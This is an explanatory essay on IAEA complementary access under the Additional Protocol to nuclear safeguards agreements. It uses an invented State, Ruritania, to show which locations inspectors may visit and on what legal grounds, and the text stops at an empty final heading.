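# Complementary access: the rights and procedure of IAEA visits under the Additional Protocol

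## What complementary access is and who takes part

Complementary access is a visit by inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to a place that their ordinary nuclear inspections do not cover. The place may be a shed beside a reactor, a factory that makes parts for uranium enrichment machines, a mine or, under tighter conditions, a building that the government has never reported to the Agency. The right to make these visits comes from the Additional Protocol, a treaty that supplements a State's older, more basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The rules are in Articles 4 to 10. Inspectors use the visits to check that a State has not left nuclear material or activities out of its reports, or to resolve doubts about those reports.

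### The safeguards agreement and its blind spot

The older treaty is the comprehensive safeguards agreement. Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Any State that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) without nuclear weapons must conclude such an agreement, based on a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the State accepts safeguards on all its source material (natural or depleted uranium, and thorium) and all its special fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium). This applies to every peaceful nuclear activity on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The IAEA has the right and duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of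 this material, solely to verify that the State does not divert it to nuclear explosives.

On paper, the agreement already covers material that a State hides, but the everyday work under it is closer to auditing. Operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, the State sends the totals to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they count and measure on site. Inspectors can do all this without a mistake and still learn nothing about material that was never declared.

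Iraq had such an agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities, but until 1991 they missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran partly in buildings next to the ones they inspected. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, attribute the failure mainly to the system itself, which in practice limited inspectors to points inside declared facilities and gave them little information about nuclear activities elsewhere in the country.

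The agreement left a second gap. It is about nuclear material, so a factory that makes enrichment equipment but handles no uranium has nothing to account for, however important it is to a weapons programme.

### Committee 24 and the Model Additional Protocol

The repair took six years. Some of it needed no new treaty, and in 1992 the IAEA changed what States must report about the design of their facilities, and when. Wider access required a further agreement, and the Agency drafted a model for one in 1996 after several years of legal study, field trials and consultation. Its Board of Governors, the body of member States that runs the Agency between general conferences, gave the draft to a negotiating group called Committee 24 to turn into a text that all could accept. The committee worked from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540),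 on 15 May 1997, according to a 2020 resolution of the IAEA's General Conference. In the same decision, the Board approved environmental sampling at places other than nuclear facilities. Inspectors collect traces, usually by wiping surfaces, to find out what nuclear material people have handled there.

Rosenthal and colleagues describe the protocol's text as a compromise between States that wanted a stronger IAEA and States that wanted to spare their industries cost and intrusion. The compromise is clearest in the protocol's two lists of equipment. Annex I covers manufacture, and Annex II covers exports. About half of Annex I concerns enrichment, and most of the rest concerns reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel), reactors and fuel fabrication. Neither list covers the making of the weapon itself or dual-use goods, meaning goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial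 uses. A firm that makes only dual-use goods therefore has nothing to declare under Annex I, and inspectors need some other ground to visit it. The IAEA once proposed that States report both imports and exports and that it verify both, but the protocol provides for regular reporting only of exports, without systematic verification.

### Which States have to admit inspectors

The 1997 text is only a model. A State must give the IAEA complementary access when its own protocol is in force. According to a draft final document of an NPT review conference, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, concluding a protocol is a State's "sovereign decision", but once in force the protocol is a legal obligation.

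Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 and has never brought it into force. According to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists each State's position at the end of 2024, Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 16 January 2016, as the text allows, but has not applied it since 23 February 2021.

On 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 States with safeguards agreements of any kind had Additional Protocols in force, according to the latest full count, in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The better figure for complementary access is 138, the number of those States that also have comprehensive safeguards agreements. The Board of Governors made the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* the standard for such States, and their protocols must contain all of its measures.

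The other six are India and the five nuclear-weapon States recognised by the NPT, and their protocols differ a good deal. The United States adopted most of the model but excludes activities of direct national security significance. According to *Additional Protocol* (2024), a reference summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, the protocols of Russia and China give inspectors no physical access to any facility, and India's has no complementary access at all.

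States disagree about whether the remaining States should adopt the protocol. The EU told the Board that the comprehensive agreement and the protocol together are "the current verification standard under the NPT". Some States without nuclear weapons reply that the comprehensive agreement is enough and that a further treaty is unnecessary and burdensome. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Egypt will not take on more obligations until Israel joins the NPT or the region agrees on a zone free of nuclear weapons. As of the centre's October 2024 summary, Argentina and Brazil, which both have significant nuclear activities, had not begun to negotiate protocols. States that have a protocol in force must let inspectors in regardless of what other States do.

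### The IAEA, the State authority and the operator

Three parties take part in a visit. The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, sends the inspectors. For each State, a group of IAEA staff works out the technically plausible routes by which that State could obtain material for a weapon, then chooses checks to cover them. Some steps on these routes would take place at declared plants, where inspectors can look for them during ordinary inspections. Other steps would take place in secret, and the IAEA reports that to detect these it relies on visits, "particularly complementary access", and on analysis of information at its offices.

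The State authority (SRA in IAEA documents) is the national or regional body that deals with the IAEA on safeguards. In many countries it is the nuclear regulator. The European Union also has a regional body, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), which is itself a party alongside the member States. The authority submits the State's reports, receives the IAEA's requests and helps the inspectors do their work.

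The operator is whoever runs the place the inspectors want to see, such as a power company, a university, or a private firm that may never have thought of itself as part of the nuclear industry. The operator has no agreement with the IAEA. The State must give access, so it needs a way under its own law to get a private owner to let the inspectors in.

Authorities and operators mostly learn the procedure from IAEA handbooks rather than from the treaty text. The IAEA states in the foreword to its general guidance that the descriptions there "have no legal status" and neither add to nor subtract from anyone's rights and obligations. The IAEA (2014) repeats this in a more practical guide to facilitating its verification work, and adds that nobody has to use the guide. Both are good evidence of how the Agency reads the rules and how visits usually run. But in a dispute over what a State owes,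 the State's own agreement and protocol govern, along with the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed working rules that the State and the IAEA agree under them.

### An invented State and its four places

An imaginary State, Ruritania, will serve as an example. It has no nuclear weapons, is party to the NPT, and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Many States with little or no nuclear material have a further protocol that suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures, but the current version is not available to any State that has or plans to build a nuclear facility. Ruritania has a reactor, so the full procedures apply.

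The reactor is a small research reactor run by a national institute. The site is the area around it that Ruritania has delimited in its declaration, including all the buildings inside. One of these is a shed that Ruritania describes as a store for tools and spare parts, and no nuclear material is supposed to be there.

In another town, a private company has a workshop that makes centrifuge rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin at very high speed inside gas centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Ruritania has declared the workshop.

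The third place is a decommissioned university laboratory. Staff worked with uranium there until the university closed the laboratory and removed the equipment. The IAEA knows the address because Ruritania used to include the laboratory's uranium in its accounts.

The last location is a trading firm's warehouse, which does not appear in Ruritania's declaration. Almost all warehouses are rightly absent from their countries' nuclear declarations, so the omission need not be a sign of bad faith.

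### What the State declares

Ruritania's declaration is the information that it owes the IAEA under Article 2 of the protocol. The content of the declaration largely decides where inspectors may go, and on what ground. The table leaves out the categories that have little bearing on access, such as the State's plans for developing its nuclear fuel cycle. (The fuel cycle is the chain of steps from the uranium mine through enrichment and the reactor to waste.)

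| What the State declares | Paragraph of Article 2 | Nuclear material at the location? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material | a.(i), b.(i) | No |
| Every building on a site, with its use and contents | a.(iii) | In some buildings |
| Manufacture and other activities listed in Annex I, with their scale | a.(iv) | Not normally |
| Uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium | a.(v) | Yes, in raw form |
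| Larger stocks of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment; material exempt from safeguards; some waste on which safeguards have ended | a.(vi)–(viii) | Yes |
| Exports of items listed in Annex II and, when the IAEA asks, confirmation of imports | a.(ix) | Not normally |

The shed belongs in the second row and the rotor workshop in the third. Under the older agreement alone, Ruritania would not have had to report either of them, because the shed is not part of the reactor and the workshop holds no uranium. The protocol grants the broadest access on the site, where, as Rosenthal and colleagues stress, the IAEA has access to every point and every building. That right would have covered Iraq's neighbouring buildings.

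### How complementary access differs from other visits

IAEA inspectors make several kinds of visits to Ruritania's reactor. The visits may look much alike to the staff at the gate, but they differ in what the inspectors have come to check.

Before the reactor started up, Ruritania sent the IAEA a description of its layout, its equipment and how nuclear material would move through it. In a design information verification, inspectors walk through the building with that description and check that the operator has built and runs the plant as described. They can repeat this throughout the plant's life, because operators alter buildings.

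Ad hoc inspections take place mainly before the State and the IAEA have agreed on detailed working rules for the facility. Inspectors use them to verify the State's first report of its nuclear material and the changes since then, and to check material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived.

Once the working rules exist, routine inspections begin. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the State's reports, count fuel elements, take measurements and check seals and cameras. They do this at strategic points, which are places in the facility that the two sides have agreed on beforehand. The IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without announcing them, but inspectors still go only to the agreed points.

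The comprehensive safeguards agreement provides for all three kinds of visit, and each starts from a facility or material that the State has reported. The agreement also provides for a special inspection, a more serious and much rarer step, when the IAEA finds its information inadequate. Complementary access is provided for in the Additional Protocol and addresses whether the State has left something out of its declarations, so it can take inspectors to a workshop with no uranium in it or a laboratory with no equipment left. Inspectors can use it only for a purpose that the protocol allows, and the State can ask for managed access, which means agreed limits on what they see or record.

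The IAEA can carry out a routine inspection and complementary access on the same day. Inspectors who count fuel in Ruritania's reactor hall in the morning may ask to look inside the storage shed in the afternoon. The same inspectors and escorts take part in both visits, but the shed is not an agreed point for routine inspection, so the right to enter it comes from the Additional Protocol.

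## Matching the purpose of a visit to a declared location

Inspectors need a legal purpose for every complementary access visit, and the purposes available depend on the type of location. Article 4.a of the Additional Protocol lists three purposes but refers to the locations only by their paragraph numbers in Article 5, so readers need both articles to understand it.

Each State signs its own version of the model text. Thirteen members of the European Union and Euratom signed theirs in September 1998. *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), the Centre for International Law's copy, follows the model closely in both articles, except for wording that divides duties between the States and Euratom.

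### The three purposes

The broadest purpose, in Article 4.a.(i), is to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities. Inspectors check whether the location contains anything the State should have reported but did not. They don't have to expect to find anything.

Under Article 4.a.(ii), inspectors can visit to resolve a question about whether the declaration is correct (nothing in it is false) and complete (the State has left nothing out), or to resolve an inconsistency relating to it. Suppose Ruritania declares that the rotor workshop makes 200 tubes a year, but the company offers customers 2,000 in its catalogue. This inconsistency gives the IAEA a purpose for a visit, although it must normally let Ruritania explain the difference first.

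Article 4.a.(iii) gives inspectors access to a place where people used to work with nuclear material, but only to the extent necessary to confirm the State's declaration that the place is decommissioned.

### Which purpose goes with which place

| Declared location | Where the State reports it | Access under | Purpose of the visit | Question or inconsistency needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a site | Art. 2.a.(iii) | 5.a.(i) | Assure absence of undeclared material and activities | No |
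| Uranium mines; uranium and thorium concentration plants | Art. 2.a.(v) | 5.a.(ii) | Same | No |
| Larger stocks of impure uranium and thorium; exempt material; some waste on which safeguards have ended | Art. 2.a.(vi)–(viii) | 5.a.(ii) | Same | No |
| Decommissioned facilities, and smaller decommissioned places where people customarily used nuclear material | Design information or another State declaration | 5.a.(iii) | Confirm decommissioned status | No |
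| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Art. 2.a.(i), 2.b.(i) | 5.b | Resolve a question or inconsistency | Yes |
| Manufacture and other activities in Annex I | Art. 2.a.(iv) | 5.b | Same | Yes |
| Places of intended use for imported Annex II equipment and materials | Art. 2.a.(ix)(b) | 5.b | Same | Yes |
| Places outside a site that the IAEA thinks may be functionally related to it | Art. 2.b.(ii) | 5.b | Same | Yes |

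The last four rows apply only outside sites. If a research laboratory or a factory is on a site, the first row applies to it.

The third row includes some places that readers might not expect. The IAEA's general guidance gives the example of a company that makes radiation shielding and keeps 21,500 kilograms of depleted uranium as feedstock. The uranium is exempt from safeguards because of its non-nuclear use, but the State must still declare it because the stock is large and the company has not yet turned it into shielding. Another example is a university with 35 grams of uranium enriched to 40 per cent, which is exempt because the quantity is small. Inspectors can visit either place without having a question to resolve.

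In the same row, some stocks of raw uranium may have no declared location. A State reports each location that holds more than ten tonnes. Stocks between one and ten tonnes count only towards a national total, which the State reports if it exceeds ten tonnes. On the wording of Article 2, a State with three depots of four tonnes each would therefore report a total of twelve tonnes and no addresses. The IAEA would have to ask for more detail before it had a declared location to visit.

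Some declared information does not give inspectors a right of access. Ruritania must report its exports of Annex II equipment, but exporting this equipment does not make a factory an Article 5.b location. Inspectors can visit the factory under 5.b if it also carries out an Annex I activity. A State's ten-year plans for its fuel cycle also do not give inspectors access to the places where it intends to build.

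### Errors in the IAEA's own summary

The IAEA prints a similar table in its practical guide to facilitating verification, and a busy official may well consult that instead of the treaty. The row for Article 5.b contains several mistakes:

- It refers to Article 2.a.(xi)(b), which does not exist, because Article 2.a stops at (x). The correct reference is 2.a.(ix)(b), on imports. The correct number appears in the next column of the same row, and also in the October 1998 corrections to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1998).
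- It includes exempt material, with the reference 2.a.(vi). Exempt material comes under 2.a.(vii), and access to it comes under Article 5.a.(ii), where the guide also has it, correctly, a few rows earlier.
- It excludes every location in Article 5.a from the 5.b category. The treaty excludes only places on a site. A factory outside any site that makes Annex I equipment and also holds fifteen tonnes of raw uranium is in both categories, so the IAEA could use either purpose there.
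- It describes Article 2.b only as privately funded research, and so leaves out the places that may be functionally related to a site.

The mistake about exempt material could do the most harm. An official who relied on that row might wrongly tell the university with 35 grams of enriched uranium that inspectors can visit only if they have a question to resolve.

### What "selective" access means

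Before it grants any access, Article 4.a prohibits the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" seeking to verify the information in the declaration. The protocol's long article of definitions includes neither word.

Inspectors routinely check an operator's accounts, but the Additional Protocol bars them from verifying a state's declaration mechanistically or systematically. They may not go through its list of buildings ticking off each one, or return to every location on a fixed cycle regardless of whether the visit would be useful. In the preamble, the parties also agree to keep the frequency and intensity of the protocol's activities to the minimum consistent with stronger and more efficient safeguards.

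States wanted these limits. The US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an analysis of the protocol for the US Senate, presents the ban as part of a balance between more effective safeguards and the need to avoid undue interference with legitimate work. The declaration reflects the same balance, since States describe their buildings and factories in general terms and need not produce detailed accounts for them.

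Article 4.a.(i) gives the IAEA access to sites and material holdings "on a selective basis". The IAEA chooses which places to visit, and the treaty sets no quota or formula for the choice. In practice, the choice should follow from an analysis of how the particular State could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA also tells operators that they might expect a request for access if they have just declared important changes to the buildings on a site.

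The word "selective" limits the IAEA's overall pattern of visits, but any single place on the site remains open to inspectors. An operator cannot object that they have no reason to suspect a particular building. The IAEA must give its reasons for a visit in writing, but they can be very general. In one case in the practical guide, inspectors visited waste treatment and storage buildings at a research reactor, and the IAEA's letter gave the purpose only as assuring the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities.

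It can be hard to tell when a series of selective visits becomes systematic. If a site has six buildings and inspectors look at two each year, they could see all of them in three years. The State might object that this is the building-by-building check the treaty forbids. The IAEA could reply that it had a reason for choosing each building when it did. If those reasons are real, the IAEA has the better argument, because the treaty bans a method of checking and sets no limit on the number of buildings visited.

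### Why a workshop needs a question and a shed does not

The IAEA says it is interested in the buildings on a site because a State could readily use them for nuclear work, drawing on the declared facility's infrastructure and expertise. Ruritania's shed is a short walk from a reactor and from people who know how to handle radioactive material.

Requiring suspicion before entry would also work poorly here, because going into a closed building may be the only way for inspectors to learn what is in it. In Iraq, a right of entry that depended on grounds for doubt might not have got inspectors into the buildings next door.

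The rotor workshop makes its tubes legally, and the company may have manufacturing methods that it does not want outsiders to see. The negotiators wanted to spare such firms, which is one reason the IAEA must have a question before it can require a visit. Ruritania reports the workshop and the scale of its operations, the IAEA compares the report with its other information, and inspectors can insist on a visit only if something does not fit.

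The protocol gives inspectors the freest access where there is nuclear material or a nuclear site, regardless of how useful a place would be to a weapons programme. Inspectors can visit the company with the depleted uranium for shielding whenever the IAEA selects it, but they need a question to resolve before they can visit a factory that makes parts for enrichment machines, even though the factory would be far more useful to such a programme.

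The need to protect industry is a fair reason for the distinction, but the distinction could leave a false declaration unchecked. If the workshop made 400 tubes a year and declared only 200, its declaration could still appear consistent. The IAEA might then have no question to raise, and so no right to visit.

How much of an obstacle this is depends on how easily a doubt counts as a "question", which the protocol does not define. A doubt about whether the declaration is complete is enough, even without evidence that the State has broken the agreement. The State Department took a narrower view for the United States, reporting that the US had told the IAEA to judge questions and inconsistencies strictly by whether the information on civil nuclear activities was complete, correct and internally consistent.

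That is the expectation of one State, and the United States is unusual because it has nuclear weapons and lawfully leaves many activities out of its declaration. A limit to civil activities protects the activities it leaves out. The same limit would do little for Ruritania, which has no weapons programme to protect. Even the American wording allows for outside information, since the IAEA can hardly judge whether a declaration is correct from the declaration alone.

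### How the site boundary changes the inspectors' rights

Ruritania sets the boundary of the reactor site in the design information it gives the IAEA. Inspectors may ask to see any place inside that boundary, including a building that Ruritania forgot to put on the map or one built after the last declaration. States update their site declarations by 15 May each year, for the previous calendar year. A shed finished in January could therefore be missing from the map for more than sixteen months, but inspectors could still ask to enter it. If they are already on the site for an inspection or to verify design information, the notice can be as short as two hours.

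If the shed stood a few metres outside the site boundary, most of this would not apply. Ruritania would probably not have to declare an ordinary tool store there. Under the rules for undeclared locations, the IAEA could request access only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and inspectors would have to start with environmental sampling.

A government with something to hide therefore has a reason to draw the site boundary tightly, but Article 18.b limits how tightly it can do so. The site must include all installations located with the facility "for the provision or use of essential services". The article gives three examples: hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material); places for treating, storing or disposing of waste; and buildings associated with Annex I activities.

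The IAEA adds that a site should generally be a geographically coherent area and that ownership makes no difference, so Ruritania cannot take a building out of the site by selling it to a contractor. The protocol does not define "co-located" or "essential services", so borderline cases are open to dispute. The IAEA encourages States to consult it when they are unsure.

The IAEA can also ask about places outside the site boundary. If it thinks a building in the next street may be functionally related to the reactor site, it can request information under Article 2.b.(ii). Ruritania must then make every reasonable effort to describe what happens in the building and identify who is responsible. Its answer adds the building to the declaration but doesn't move the boundary. Access to the building falls under Article 5.b, so inspectors still need a question or inconsistency to resolve.

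To avoid such requests, the IAEA recommends that States include all functionally related installations in the site from the start. The drawback for the State is that inspectors can then enter those buildings without first raising a question.

The boundary also remains after a reactor stops running. If Ruritania shut down its reactor and removed the fuel but left the equipment usable, the protocol would class the reactor as "closed-down", and inspectors could still visit any place on the site. Once the reactor is decommissioned, they have access only as needed to confirm its status, unless the location still counts as a site because of another facility. A State could therefore gain by declaring a reactor decommissioned too early, which is a good reason to let the IAEA check the reactor's status.

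### Sorting Ruritania's places

If Ruritania states that a shed on its reactor site holds tools and spare parts, inspectors do not have to doubt the statement to enter the shed. Because the shed is on the site, it comes under Article 5.a.(i), which lets them enter to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities.

The workshop is in another town and Ruritania declared it under Article 2.a.(iv), so it comes under Article 5.b. The IAEA can insist on a visit only to resolve a question or inconsistency, such as the one about the catalogue. Otherwise, it can ask Ruritania for more detail about the declaration or accept an invitation to visit.

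The university laboratory comes under Article 5.a.(iii) if it meets the definition of "decommissioned" in Article 18.c. The university must have removed the essential structures and equipment or made them inoperable, so that nobody can use the laboratory to handle nuclear material. Nobody may be storing nuclear material there either, so even a jar of uranium in a cupboard would disqualify it.

One passage of the IAEA's practical guide mentions visits to confirm decommissioned status only for facilities decommissioned before the State's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force. Neither the table in the same guide nor the treaty sets this limit. Inspectors can therefore visit Ruritania's laboratory to confirm its decommissioned status, even though it closed after the agreement entered into force.

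If the university had removed the uranium but left the equipment in working order, the laboratory would be closed down but not decommissioned. A small closed-down location counts as a site only if it had hot cells, or if people there did work related to conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing. A laboratory where students only measured uranium samples would not qualify. On a literal reading, it would be neither a site nor a decommissioned location, and inspectors would have less access to it than if the university had removed the equipment too.

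The case is borderline if the rotor company moves its workshop to a plot beside the reactor institute. The new building is outside the institute's fence and has its own gate, but it gets electricity and cooling water from the institute. Ruritania leaves the site boundary at the fence and argues that a private factory is not part of a research reactor.

The workshop belongs inside the boundary, whoever owns it, because it uses the institute's power and water and Article 18.b expressly mentions buildings associated with Annex I activities. Ruritania has a better argument than ownership, which is that the article covers only installations that provide or use essential services, and that a factory next door does neither. If the workshop had its own power and water, the answer would be less certain, because the IAEA could rely on the express mention of such buildings and Ruritania on the words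 about essential services.

Once the workshop is part of the site, Article 5.b no longer applies to it, and inspectors can visit without having a question to resolve. The company would still be making the same tubes, but it would lose the protection it had in the other town because it moved next to a reactor.

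## Reaching locations the State has not declared

Ruritania did not declare its trading firm's warehouse, so inspectors have no right to visit it as a declared location. They can still get in under Article 5.c, which lets the IAEA name any other location in the country, including a farm, an army barracks or a private house, and ask for access.

The IAEA can seek access to an undeclared location only to resolve a question or inconsistency about the State's declaration, and it has to begin with location-specific environmental sampling.

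### Sampling at one named place

Under Article 18.f, which defines this kind of sampling, inspectors collect air, water, vegetation, soil, smears (wipes from surfaces) or similar samples at the location the IAEA has named and in its immediate vicinity. The samples must help the IAEA judge whether that location is free of undeclared nuclear material and activities. At the warehouse, inspectors could wipe the floor and take soil from the yard, but they would need a new request to go on to the firm's other premises.

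Sampling had proved useful before States negotiated the protocol. According to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1995 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, sampling played a key part in exposing Iraq's weapons programme. In North Korea, similar techniques helped the IAEA find inconsistencies.

The drawback is that inspectors may do little at first except take environmental samples. Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, points out in *IAEA Safeguards* that they have no right even to visual observation until the sample results have failed to resolve the question, and that the analysis takes months. Inspectors can hardly avoid seeing the room they sample, but they have no right to tour the building at this stage.

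Sampling also works best where people have handled nuclear material, and some work towards a weapon involves none. If the warehouse held crates of unused rotor tubes, the samples could show no trace of nuclear material. That would not settle a question about rotor tubes, so the IAEA could ask to look around. By then, Ruritania would have had months to move the crates.

### What may prompt a request

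Suppose a newspaper publishes shipping papers showing that the warehouse received thirty tonnes of uranium as concentrate. Ruritania's declaration should include a stock of that size at one location, so its absence raises a question about whether the declaration is complete.

The IAEA can rely on a newspaper report, because it may use all the information available to it to identify a question. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) shows this from the records of Committee 24. South Korea had proposed that, for sampling at places without declared nuclear material, a question could come only from the State's own information and from complementary access. The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, objected that this would exclude open sources, and no other State supported the proposal.

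Some States also wanted to remove the word "completeness" from the grounds for access. That would have made Article 5.c nearly useless, because the usual complaint about an undeclared location is that the State left it out. Brazil wanted to require a "significant" inconsistency. The committee refused, because a State could then have contested a request by arguing that the inconsistency was too small. The Secretariat decides whether there is a question, although it should consult the State as far as practical.

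Goldschmidt expects a State with something to hide to dispute the request anyway. It would argue that a public allegation is not enough to raise a question, especially one from an opposition group. The negotiating record weighs against that argument, but the State could still gain time by making it.

The State would have a better argument if the allegation concerned something it did not have to declare. If the newspaper had reported only that the firm was trading in dual-use machine tools, the IAEA would have found it harder to show that the declaration was incomplete.

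### How the State's duty weakens

Ruritania must provide access to all the locations covered by Article 5, but for some of them the protocol also specifies what Ruritania must do if it cannot.

| Class of location | Basic duty | If the State is unable to provide access |
|---|---|---|
| 5.a: sites, declared nuclear material, mines, decommissioned places | Provide access | No alternative in the article |
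| 5.b: other declared locations, such as the rotor workshop | Provide access | Make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA's requirements, without delay, through other means |
| 5.c: any other location the IAEA names | Provide access for sampling | Make the same effort, at adjacent locations or through other means |

Under Articles 5.b and 5.c, the State must direct its effort at what the IAEA needs. Ruritania can't meet this obligation by offering access to an irrelevant location, such as a car park across town. But it is only required to make an effort, so if a serious effort fails, it may have met its obligation even though the IAEA's question remains unanswered.

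Correcting a declaration can change a location's class and give the IAEA stronger access rights. If Ruritania declared the thirty tonnes of uranium in response to the newspaper report, the warehouse would move from 5.c to 5.a. Inspectors could then visit it without a question to resolve, and Ruritania could no longer offer other means instead of access.

### The dispute in Committee 24

The IAEA's early drafts would have allowed it to take samples anywhere in a State without stating a purpose. Many governments doubted that they could guarantee such access. In most countries, people can expect more privacy where the State regulates them less. Nuclear plant operators are used to official visitors, but the IAEA might name a place with no nuclear or even commercial activity. To guarantee access everywhere, governments would have had to bring a great many private activities under some form of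 State control. Germany argued that existing rules, such as those on industrial safety, did not always give officials enough authority, and the committee accepted this.

To meet the concern, the drafts allowed States to take account of constitutional obligations on property rights, searches and seizures. Germany wanted to protect individual rights under every article. Spain, supported by Japan, argued that parts of the draft conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. Spain proposed a strict duty for places under State control and a best-efforts duty for non-nuclear activities outside State control.

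Australia replied that treaty obligations prevail over domestic law, and that States could not join a treaty and then use their domestic circumstances to avoid it. The United States, France and several others supported Australia. The United States also warned that the IAEA would be "fighting the last war" if it could not deal with undeclared sites. Iraq had hidden work next to declared facilities, but another State might hide it elsewhere.

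The Secretariat suggested a solution from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a State that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide alternative means. The United Kingdom also thought that a duty of "every reasonable effort" could meet the constitutional concerns. The committee's chairman then dropped the references to constitutions from the rules for places without nuclear material. He kept the requirement from earlier drafts that a State unable to provide access satisfy the IAEA in some other way.

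Australia preferred "all possible measures", but most speakers accepted "every reasonable effort", and the chairman recorded that this was a serious obligation. Mexico had objected to the same phrase in the rules on declarations, saying that it was imprecise and might create loopholes.

Under the compromise, the IAEA can request access to any location in the country, but only if it has a question to resolve. A government that cannot provide access can meet its obligation in another way. The preamble requires the IAEA to take into account the need to respect the rights of individuals.

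### When a State is "unable" to provide access

The protocol doesn't define "unable". In two of the early drafts, a State could count as unable only because of its constitutional obligations. The final text doesn't specify a cause, so a State can cite other obstacles, but its constitution no longer has special status as an excuse.

Suppose the trading firm refuses to open the warehouse, and a Ruritanian court denies officials a warrant because the constitution protects private premises. The negotiators worried about this kind of case, and Ruritania can fairly say it is unable to provide access. It must then look for alternatives without delay. It might let inspectors take soil from the public road beside the loading bay, or give them the customs records for the thirty tonnes.

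Ruritania would have a weaker case if its parliament had never passed a law allowing officials to bring inspectors onto private property, because it could have passed one before any inspector arrived. During the negotiations, the Secretariat cited the established principle that a State cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking international law.

Practical obstacles rarely justify more than a delay. If the owner is abroad with the only key, the State can call a locksmith. If the building is in danger of collapse, the State may have to keep everyone out for weeks, but inspectors could still take samples in the yard.

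### Military bases

The protocol does not exempt military bases in States without nuclear weapons. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a memorandum for the US Congress, states that both the comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol permit access to military facilities. An undeclared Ruritanian base outside any nuclear site falls under Article 5.c, like the warehouse.

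The United States has more protection because it is a nuclear-weapon State. It may exclude activities of direct national security significance, and it may also use managed access to protect them. According to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, States without nuclear weapons do not have this right. Ruritania can ask for managed access on the ordinary grounds, which are proliferation-sensitive information, safety, physical protection and commercial secrets, but do not include military secrecy as such.

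Ruritania might claim to be "unable" to provide access to the base. That would be a poor description, because the government commands its own army and needs no warrant to enter. Spain's proposal would have applied the strict duty to places under State control. The final text does not make that distinction, so its wording could still allow Ruritania to rely on the exception for a base.

A State should need a real obstacle, such as unexploded shells on the ground, to claim that it is unable to give access under Article 5.c. A government that keeps inspectors out to protect secrets is unwilling, not unable, to give access. If secrecy counted as inability, a State could put a weapons programme beyond Article 5.c by giving it to the army, and Goldschmidt notes that the military would probably take part in such a programme anyway.

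The IAEA may prefer an invitation to a base even if it has a right to enter. At Iran's Parchin military site, it agreed to a "visit" instead of requesting complementary access because, according to Goldschmidt, a visit allowed inspectors some visual observation.

### Places the State offers

Under Article 8, Ruritania may invite the IAEA to a location beyond those covered by Articles 5 and 9, or ask it to carry out verification at a particular location. The IAEA must make every reasonable effort to act on the request without delay.

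If the newspaper is wrong about the uranium, inviting the inspectors in may be the quickest way for Ruritania to settle the question. The rule that inspectors must start with sampling applies to access under Article 5.c, not to a voluntary invitation, so Ruritania could let them look through the whole warehouse on the first day. It could also show them the firm's books.

A visit by invitation is less useful as evidence if the State has had time to prepare. Inspectors who find an empty warehouse three weeks after the newspaper report will know only that it is empty now. They can still take samples if Ruritania agrees. The invitation also does not prevent the IAEA from making its own request under Article 5.c.

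### Wide-area sampling

Article 5.c applies only when the IAEA has a particular place in mind. If it has none, Article 9 provides for wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors would take samples at a set of locations to draw conclusions about a whole area. For example, they might take water and soil at points along a river valley to look for signs of a hidden nuclear plant.

The purposes in Article 4, and its need for a question to resolve, apply to access under Article 5. Article 9 does not repeat them, so on the text alone the IAEA would not need a question about any of the sampling points. If Ruritania could not provide access to one of these points, it would have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at alternative locations.

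The IAEA cannot use Article 9 yet, because the Board of Governors must first approve wide-area environmental sampling and the procedures for it. The IAEA must also consult the State concerned. Germany proposed requiring Board approval, and Belgium asked for the consultations.

Some of the doubts were technical. China told the Board that nobody had established that wide-area sampling was feasible or effective. European States were concerned about using it where borders are close and rivers cross several countries with different levels of nuclear activity. Traces found in one country might have come from a neighbour upstream.

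Belgium also questioned whether a binding treaty should contain a provision whose full implications nobody knew. The Secretariat answered that including the article would save States from having to amend the protocol if the technology improved. The committee did not make feasibility and cost formal conditions in the text, although the Board would probably consider both.

According to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, nobody had brought the necessary arrangements before the Board by 2002. In 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues still described a Board decision as yet to come. No approval appears to have followed, so inspectors have to rely on sampling at named locations.

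### Special inspections

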